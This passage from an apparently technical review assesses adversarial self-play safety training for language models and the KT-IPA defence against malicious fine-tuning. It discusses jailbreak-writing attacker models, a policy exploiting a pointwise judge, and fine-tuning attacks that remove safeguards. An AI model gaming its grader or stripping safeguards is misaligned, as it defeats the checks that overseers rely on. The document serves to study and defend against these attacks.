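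### Forgetting, and two roles in one network

In $xy$, the players keep returning to earlier positions. Safety training could cycle in the same way. The attacker switches from role play to translation, the defender learns to resist translation but loses its resistance to role play, and the attacker then returns to role play. Researchers can detect this by testing old attackers on new defenders, as Wen and colleagues did when they judged that MAGIC's training had stabilised.

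In Adversarial Self-Distillation, attacks on Llama succeeded more often after the tenth round than after the seventh, which may be a sign of forgetting. But the increase was only eight requests in a single run, and the judge's errors could account for some of it. Forgetting is a plausible danger, but these studies offer little direct evidence of it.

Putting both roles in one network adds the conflict between gradients that Wen and colleagues criticise. Comparing both roles' rewards with a shared average is a mistake that can make this conflict much worse. Suppose the defender's rewards average 1 and the attacker's average $-1$. If training compares every reward with the overall average of 0, it reinforces nearly everything the defender writes and discourages nearly everything the attacker writes, including its best attacks. This is why Liu and colleagues standardise the rewards separately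 for each role.

The remaining conflict seems to depend partly on chance. Liu and colleagues compared two Llama checkpoints trained with the same random seed for choosing prompts. At step 200, one had begun refusing to write attacks, while the other completed every request the researchers examined. The one that refused was also somewhat safer as a defender and somewhat less willing to answer benign prompts, as one would expect if a single tendency to refuse affected both roles.

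Separate networks remove this conflict but don't guarantee stable training. Paulus and colleagues also trained a version of AdvGame with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several outputs and favours those above the group's average. The rewards fluctuated widely, and the defender's performance declined during training.

### AdvGame with one part removed

The most useful evidence about what steadies these games comes from ablations by Paulus and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B with one part of AdvGame changed at a time. The first three columns are attack success rates in percent, and the last is the Arena-Hard score.

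| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 55.5 |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 61.8 |
| Pointwise judge | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |
| No weight averaging | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |

On WildJailbreak, the full method lowered the success rate by 61 percentage points. The reduction was 41 points smaller without weight averaging, 22 points smaller with a different judge, and 8 points smaller with a fixed attacker. In this test, the averaging and the judge mattered much more than training the attacker, although the paper's conclusion lists training the attacker first among its critical design choices.

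The judge's effect is a clear case of a model exploiting its grader. A pairwise judge compares both replies and picks the better one, while a pointwise judge scores each reply separately and the higher score wins. During training, the pointwise version looked better because both players earned higher rewards, but it was much less safe on the tests. A judge with 7 billion parameters also gave higher rewards than one with 32 billion, which Paulus and colleagues again read as a warning sign. The pairwise judge may be better because some tricks cancel out. If a polite opening adds two points to any score, it can decide a contest between replies scored separately, but a judge that sees the same opening on both replies has to compare the rest.

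This ranking rests on one study. The effect of averaging is too large to dismiss as chance, and a variant of AdvGame with a different loss but the same averaging scored almost the same as the main version, with 4.7% on HarmBench and 7.8% on WildJailbreak. The effect of the attacker is less certain. Holding AdvGame's attacker fixed changed the WildJailbreak success rate by 8.1 points, which is no larger than the variation in Self-RedTeam, where the rate across eight Llama checkpoints averaged 24.0%, plus or minus 8.1 points. The two methods may not be equally noisy, but Paulus and colleagues give only one figure for each ablation.

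The "fixed" attacker was also competent. It learned to produce the right format, was instructed to be creative, and wrote fresh rewrites throughout training. The comparison therefore shows what further training adds to a competent attacker, but not what happens without an attacker. MAGIC's ablations test that. A defender trained on plain harmful requests, with no attacker, had the same attack success rate on WildJailbreak as one trained with a frozen attacker, 12.7%. But it answered only 49.6% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts, compared with 91.6% for the defender trained with a frozen attacker and 96.8% for the full method. The attacker there helped mainly by preventing needless refusals, which the AdvGame ablation table doesn't measure.

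The tests in that table also used attacks written in advance. A defender trained against an improving attacker might have a larger advantage against attacks that adapt to it, such as PAIR.

The strongest reason for caution is that weight averaging had the opposite effect when Paulus and colleagues added it to the GRPO version in the same paper. Attack success rose from 14.9% to 33.6% on HarmBench, from 22.3% to 55.6% on WildJailbreak and from 31.7% to 63.7% on DAN. The averaged version was less safe than the original model on two of the three tests. The study therefore supports averaging only as part of one recipe on one model.

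### How averaging works

AdvGame keeps a second copy of each model whose weights are an exponential moving average of the trained model's weights $\theta_t$:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1}=d\,\bar\theta_t+(1-d)\,\theta_t,\qquad d=0.95.$$

With a decay rate of 0.95, a sudden change in the trained model moves the average of its weights by only 5% of that change in one step, and the average mostly reflects the last few dozen steps. (The paper prints the two averaging coefficients in reverse, but it calls 0.95 the decay rate, which normally means the share of the old average that is kept.) Averaging is safe here because successive versions of one model have very similar weights. Averaging two unrelated networks would usually produce a network that works badly.

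The averaged copies write the attacks and replies used for training, and they are also the models the researchers keep at the end. Removing the averaging changes both uses, so the ablation can't show which matters more.

The $xy$ game suggests that averaging helps when the average is kept as the result, but can hurt when the players respond to it during training. If players who take turns circle the equilibrium at a distance of about 1.4, a moving average of their positions circles at about 0.6, so keeping the average is a clear gain. But if the players move simultaneously and each responds to the other's average, they are reacting to old information, and their distance from the equilibrium grows by about 3% a step, compared with 0.5% without averaging.

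Something that $xy$ leaves out must therefore help explain AdvGame's improvement. Paulus and colleagues suggest that averaging stops the models from overfitting to each other's latest changes. The learning method also matters. The main version of AdvGame uses a form of DPO, whose loss needs only a better reply and a worse one, both of which may have been written by another model. GRPO is meant to learn from the current model's own outputs, which could explain why the same averaging did so much damage in the GRPO version.

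### How a KL penalty works

A KL penalty adds the curvature that $xy$ lacks. The equivalent in that game is to charge each player for moving away from a starting point $(x_0,y_0)$:

$$f(x,y)=xy+\frac{\beta}{2}(x-x_0)^2-\frac{\beta}{2}(y-y_0)^2.$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.1$, simultaneous steps now converge, at the same rate as extra-gradient steps did without a penalty. With $\beta$ below about 0.05, the players still spiral outwards. The penalty also changes where they settle. Starting from $(1,1)$ with $\beta=0.1$, they end up near $(-0.09,\,0.11)$, 0.14 from the true solution. With $\beta=1$, they end up at $(0,1)$, a distance of 1 from it. In safety training, a strong penalty similarly makes learning steadier but keeps more of the original model's harmful behaviour.

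The penalty also affects how varied the attacks are. AdvGame's ideal attacker chooses prompts by the same formula as its ideal defender chooses replies, so a smaller $\beta$ favours the best-rewarded prompts more strongly. Suppose two tricks start out equally likely, with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$ the attacker uses the better one 73% of the time, and with $\beta=0.01$ it uses it more than 99.99% of the time. A penalty that is too weak therefore lets the attacker settle on one trick even if the other works nearly as well. AdvGame uses $\beta=0.1$ and Self-RedTeam uses 0.01, but these values aren't directly comparable because the papers' rewards are on different scales. Neither paper lists a run without the penalty, so its contribution to stability is theoretical and untested in both papers.

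### How replay works

Replay means continuing to train on earlier material. In the example with $0.2xy-\cos y$, the defender stays at the best answer only if it trains on both attacks together, which shows why replaying attacks can help. R2D2's partly refreshed pool of suffixes served a similar purpose. Self-RedTeam uses each new attack once, immediately after generating it, but leaves half of its training prompts unaltered, so the defender keeps training on plain requests however strange the attacks become.

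PATCHER's results were weaker when it reused its attack vectors for longer, which suggests that old attacks become less useful as the defender changes. An attack pool therefore needs new attacks as well as old ones, and someone has to decide how many of each to include.

Trainers can also replay ordinary answers to keep the model from losing general skills. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B. The last column is the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following.

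| Training | HarmBench attacks succeeding | WildJailbreak attacks succeeding | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.8% | 86.4% | 33.4 |
| Self-play only | 7.6% | 31.8% | 20.7 |
| Self-play with ordinary answers | 16.1% | 48.9% | 34.9 |

Replaying ordinary answers fully restored the model's ability to follow instructions, but it reversed about 40% of the improvement on HarmBench and 30% of that on WildJailbreak. By using replay, the trainers chose a different balance between safety and usefulness without changing $\lambda$ or any other explicit weight on harm.

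## Replacing the minimax objective with a prospect-theory value function

Weight averaging, KL penalties and replay can stabilize minimax training, but they don't change its objective. Cheng and colleagues want to replace that objective with a value function from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses. They first argue that a "symmetrical" function for benign and malicious output is difficult to construct. They add that such a function is "crucial for effective minimax-style loss training", citing two works.

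### The works cited for symmetry

Gazzan and Sheldon (2023), in *An Enhanced Minimax Loss Function Technique in Generative Adversarial Network*, try to detect ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. There is little data on what these programs do before they start encrypting, so a network called the generator invents more. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell invented records from real ones. Both train on the same quantity,

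$$V=\mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))],$$

where $D(x)$ is the probability the discriminator gives that record $x$ is real, and $G(z)$ is a record invented from random numbers $z$. One network tries to raise $V$ and the other to lower it, so the game is zero-sum.

Gazzan and Sheldon's improvement gives the two terms unequal weights, and they don't discuss symmetry as a requirement. They add a coefficient $(1+a)/R$, where $a$ is the number of records invented so far and $R$ the number of real ones. With 8,000 real records, the coefficient is 0.01 after 79 invented ones and 0.5 after 3,999. As it grows, weight shifts from the generator's term to the discriminator's. In their longest training run, with the most input features, accuracy was 99.5%, compared with 97.7% for the standard version. If anything, this suggests that unequal weights can help. They do describe standard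 training of this kind as prone to instability and collapse, which supports the separate worry about instability.

The other work is even further from the subject. *Efficient Minimax Optimal Global Optimization of Lipschitz Continuous Multivariate Functions* (Gokcesu and Gokcesu, 2022) seeks the minimum of a single unknown function by evaluating it at chosen points. There is no second player to train. "Minimax optimal" here means that, on the worst possible function, no algorithm closes the gap to the minimum at a faster rate. After $T$ evaluations in $n$ dimensions, the average gap is at most proportional to $L\sqrt{n}\,T^{-1/n}$, where $L$ limits how steep the function can be. Halving this bound takes $2^n$ times as many evaluations, or about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions, so the method is useless for training billions of parameters directly. The paper doesn't discuss symmetry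 either.

### Which symmetry the claim needs

The claim could be true despite its weak citations, but only if some kind of symmetry is both hard to construct and necessary for minimax training. None of the usual meanings of "symmetry" seems to meet both conditions.

Exactly opposed payoffs have the strongest theoretical case for being necessary, because von Neumann's theorem assumes them. They are also easy to construct, since trainers can give the attacker the defender's loss with its sign flipped. Mirror-image terms, which reward good text and penalise harmful text by the same formula, are harder to get right, because a sign-flipped log-likelihood keeps lowering the probability of harmful text however low it already is. But minimax training doesn't need mirror-image terms. PATCHER has no term that penalises harmful text, and Tamirisa and colleagues deliberately gave TAR's defender a loss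 that wasn't the reverse of the attacker's. Equal weights are easy to set but often undesirable, and the players don't have to share a network.

The mirror-image meaning still fits the wording best, although the most obvious mirror image works badly as the harmful term. A bounded function could avoid that problem without giving up symmetry, and the function that Cheng and colleagues borrow is symmetrical.

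### How KTO scores an answer

This approach borrows Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed for ordinary preference alignment. KTO starts from a formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992 to people's choices between gambles. People judge an outcome against a reference point $z_0$, such as the money they have now. A gain of size $g$ has a value of $g^{\alpha}$, and a loss of the same size has a value of $-\lambda g^{\alpha}$. With the median estimates, $\alpha=0.88$ and $\lambda=2.25$, a gain of \$100 has a value of 57.5 and a loss of \$100 has a value of −129.5. A gain of \$200 has a value of 105.9, less than twice that of a \$100 gain.

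In KTO, the outcome is the change in a text's log-probability since training began,

$$r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Someone labels each text desirable or undesirable, without having to pair it with a better or worse one. The value is then

$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big) & \text{if the text is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big) & \text{if it is undesirable,}\end{cases}$$

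and training minimises the average of $\lambda_y-v$, where $\lambda_y$ is the weight for that kind of text. Ethayarajh and colleagues use the S-shaped function $\sigma$ because the exponent in the original formula made training numerically unstable. It stays between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, usually 0.1, controls how quickly it flattens.

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence from the reference model, which measures how far the model has moved overall. To estimate it with little compute, the algorithm pairs each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages $r$ over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. If training makes a good answer more likely only by making that style of text more likely for every prompt, $z_0$ rises along with $r$ and the loss doesn't improve.

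Suppose $\beta=0.1$, $z_0=2$ and both weights equal 1. If training raises the probability of each token in a good 100-token answer from 0.8 to 0.9, then $r=100\log(0.9/0.8)=11.8$, the value is $\sigma(0.98)=0.73$, and the loss is 0.27. If it also lowers the probability of each token in a harmful 100-token answer from 0.9 to 0.8, then $r=-11.8$, the value is $\sigma(1.38)=0.80$, and the loss is 0.20. Setting $\lambda_U=2$ would double both the loss on the harmful answer and the gradient that lowers its probability.

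The next table shows the loss at different values of $r-z_0$, again with both weights equal to 1. The last column is the size of the loss gradient with respect to the text's log-probability. This size is the same for both kinds of text.

| $r-z_0$ | Loss if desirable | Loss if undesirable | Size of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000005 |
| −10 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.020 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
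| 10 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 0.000005 |

The two loss columns mirror each other, so it isn't hard to write a symmetrical function over good and bad text. This one is bounded in both directions.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested the effect of removing these properties, using a 7-billion-parameter model. Using $-\log\sigma$ as the loss, which removes what they call the symmetry of the value function, lowered accuracy from 53.5% to 42.5% on grade-school mathematics and from 52.6% to 43.2% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Replacing the S-curve with a straight line, which amounts to using the sign-flipped log-likelihood for bad text, reduced BBH accuracy to 6.1%, compared with 46.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. The MMLU score barely changed, at 57.3%, so a multiple-choice test again failed to reveal serious damage.

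KTO generally matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. But these experiments measured helpfulness and reasoning, with no adversary searching for harmful answers.

### The hardest examples get the weakest push

KTO also pushes less against a harmful answer that has become much more likely than it was under the reference model. Suppose an attack raises the probability of each token in a 100-token harmful answer from 0.3 to 0.9, so that $r=110$. With $z_0=2$, the push against that answer is about 12,000 times weaker than at $r=z_0$. Under Negative Preference Optimization, the push instead grows toward twice its starting strength.

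Ethayarajh and colleagues see some benefit in ignoring examples that the model gets badly wrong, because those examples may be mislabeled. They also warn that KTO can ignore examples that are hard but necessary to learn. This seems like a serious drawback in adversarial training, because the attacker searches for the model's worst failures.

It may affect the method of Cheng and colleagues, depending on whether they apply the value function to the model before or after an attack. Their formula for the value function does not include an attack, and their pseudocode leaves out the value function, so neither shows which they do.

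### KT-IPA as printed

The full method, KT-IPA, combines an initial safeguard, an adversarial stage called IPA, and the value function. The first two are very close to TAR, and the pseudocode for IPA matches that of Tamirisa and colleagues almost line by line. The value function is KTO's, with the initially safeguarded model as the reference model.

Several of the printed equations would train the model in the wrong direction. The adversarial objective is

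$$\min_\theta\max_A\Big(\mathbb{E}_A\big[L_{\text{evil}}(A(\theta))\big]-\lambda L_{\text{benign}}(\theta)\Big).$$

$L_{\text{evil}}$ is the loss on hazardous data and $L_{\text{benign}}$ is the loss on benign data. The objective subtracts the benign loss, so minimising it favours models that do worse on benign data. For example, with $\lambda=1$ and a hazardous loss of 1, a good model with a benign loss of 2 scores −1, while a ruined model with a benign loss of 10 scores −9 and is ranked as better. The minus sign was correct in an earlier formula, where the benign term was an accuracy score. The pseudocode is also correct, because it adds the two gradients.

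The hazardous loss is hard to interpret too. It is the cross-entropy on pairs $(x,y)$ from the hazardous dataset, and the algorithm lowers it. If $y$ is the hazardous text, lowering the loss trains the model to write that text. The loss makes sense only if $y$ is a safe replacement, which Cheng and colleagues don't specify.

The loss is then the average of $\lambda_y v$, whereas KTO's is the average of $\lambda_y - v$. The value $v$ is high when good text has become more likely or harmful text less likely, so minimising it makes good text less likely and harmful text more likely. The weight $\lambda_y$ also multiplies $v$ despite already appearing inside it, so a weight of 3 would act like a weight of 9.

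The printed value function also uses the plain ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where KTO and *MR-Align*, a later paper on factual accuracy that uses KTO, have its logarithm. In the earlier example, the harmful answer's ratio falls from 1 to 0.0000077. If $z_0$ stays at 2, the answer's value rises from 0.55 to 0.80 with the logarithm, but only from 0.525 to 0.550, its maximum, with the plain ratio. With the plain ratio, the gradient also shrinks in proportion to the ratio, so training would almost stop while each harmful token still had a probability of 0.8. The good answer's ratio is about 130,000, which puts its value so close to 1 that training on it would stop as well.

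Finally, the minimax formula takes a maximum over attacks of an average over attacks, but the algorithm only averages, as TAR's does.

Most of these are probably mistakes in the write-up, because training with the printed signs should have ruined benign accuracy, and the reported accuracy is high. But nobody could reproduce the method from the equations alone.

### What the value function changed

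Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on the WMDP questions about hazardous biology, before and after 28 fine-tuning attacks. The attacks varied the data, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. Most ran for 1,000 steps according to the list of attacks, although the text gives a default of 2,000. Benign accuracy is accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects. All figures are percentages, and the last column is an average over the attacks.

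| Version | Value function | Benign | Hazardous, before attack | Hazardous, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | No | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Full method | No | 56.9 | 24.0 | 31.5 |
| Full method | Yes | 66.9 | 24.0 | 31.3 |
| Without adversarial training | No | 59.5 | 27.8 | 60.5 |
| Without initial safeguard | No | 61.5 | 48.5 | 47.5 |
| Without initial safeguard | Yes | 62.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
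| Without consistency penalty | No | 49.5 | 27.5 | 40.5 |
| Without consistency penalty | Yes | 51.5 | 27.5 | 33.5 |

(The consistency penalty keeps the model's outputs on benign text close to the original ones.)

In the full method, the value function restored 10 percentage points of benign accuracy and barely changed resistance to attack. That resistance came mainly from adversarial training, without which accuracy on hazardous questions returned to 60.5% after the attacks. Cheng and colleagues present the value function as an alternative to a minimax structure, but they do not report results for it without adversarial training. Their evidence therefore supports using it alongside adversarial training but does not show whether it can replace the adversary.

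Even the gain in benign accuracy may not be reliable. In the two reduced versions, adding the value function raised benign accuracy by only 0.5 and 2 points, but lowered post-attack hazardous accuracy by 8 and 7 points. Each version has only one figure, with no measure of variation between runs. TAR's results varied a lot between random seeds, so these might too.

The results for individual attacks are also mixed. Cheng and colleagues point to improvements of over 10% on two attacks and 26% on another. If these are percentage points, they add up to at least 46. But the two averages differ by only 0.2 points, or 5.6 points in total over 28 attacks, so the other 25 attacks must have done better against the version with the value function, by about 1.6 points on average. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that KT-IPA remained vulnerable to the two attacks that used parameter-efficient fine-tuning,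 which trains only a small number of weights, so an attacker would choose one of those.

### Baselines, labels and weights

The comparison omits TAR, although KT-IPA follows TAR's algorithm and test design. In the TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues reported 54.7% benign accuracy and 35.2% hazardous accuracy after 26 attacks. The undefended model has identical scores in both papers, so the tests are probably similar, but TAR's attacks ran for 500 steps by default. Without the value function, the full method scores close to TAR, as expected from nearly the same algorithm. KT-IPA keeps about 12 points more benign accuracy than TAR, which would be a valuable improvement if it held up with the same attacks and several seeds.

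The benign score of 66.9% also excludes subjects related to the hazard, so we can't tell from it whether a biologist could still use the model. The WMDP questions test expert knowledge that is only a proxy for hazardous knowledge, so a model that lost much of its advanced biology would look like a success.

Cheng and colleagues sorted the training data by subject in a similar way. They took biology passages from a large text collection, sorted them with automatic labels and then decided by hand which ones could help someone make a weapon. This left 7,668 hazardous passages and 43,515 benign ones. The value function depends on these labels as much as a minimax loss does, so researchers still have to decide what counts as harmful.

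It doesn't remove the choice of weights either. Cheng and colleagues set both to 1, which is KTO's default. But Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend adjusting them to the amount of data, so that

$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D n_D}{\lambda_U n_U}\le 1.5,$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. They suggest going below 1 when avoiding bad output matters more, as in preventing toxicity. If training drew passages in proportion to their numbers, equal weights would give a ratio of 5.7. Meeting the recommendation would take a $\lambda_U$ of 3.8 to 5.7, and a safety-first setting would need more. The effect can be large. In KTO's own tests, halving $\lambda_D$ lowered BBH accuracy from 52.6% to 30.5%.

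### The 10,000-step test

Cheng and colleagues also claim that KT-IPA withstands 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned the model on text about hazardous chemistry, the attacker's cross-entropy stopped falling after about 200 steps and stayed above 6. A cross-entropy of 6 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 400 for each correct token. A model protected with LLMU, an older unlearning method, failed in under 100 steps.

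The claim is based on one attack at one learning rate, for which Cheng and colleagues report only the loss and not a score on the chemistry questions. A loss that stays this high for thousands of steps may mean the attacker's training broke down early, which a different learning-rate schedule might fix. TAR's loss curve looked similar, and Qi and colleagues later broke that defence with other seeds and schedules. Cheng and colleagues write that earlier studies of adversarial training typically went up to 100 steps, but the first version of the TAR paper had already claimed resistance to 5,000.

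### Later use

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of KT-IPA. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) survey fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning, including KT-IPA. They classify it by two of its parts, removing harmful information from the activations and training against simulated attacks. In their view, every defence in the survey protects against a limited model of the attacker, and nothing enforces that protection once the weights are public.

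They tested six of the other defences on four open-weight models at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. In each run, they fine-tuned the defended model for three passes over 9,000 harmful answers. Every model ended more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models ended within 0.013 of the undefended one. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in several runs the attack also damaged the model's general abilities.

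Two of the six, Booster and CTRAP, also train against a simulated attack, though it is much shorter than those used in KT-IPA's tests. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about KT-IPA. But Zloczower and colleagues used LoRA, a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and KT-IPA was still vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning in its own tests.
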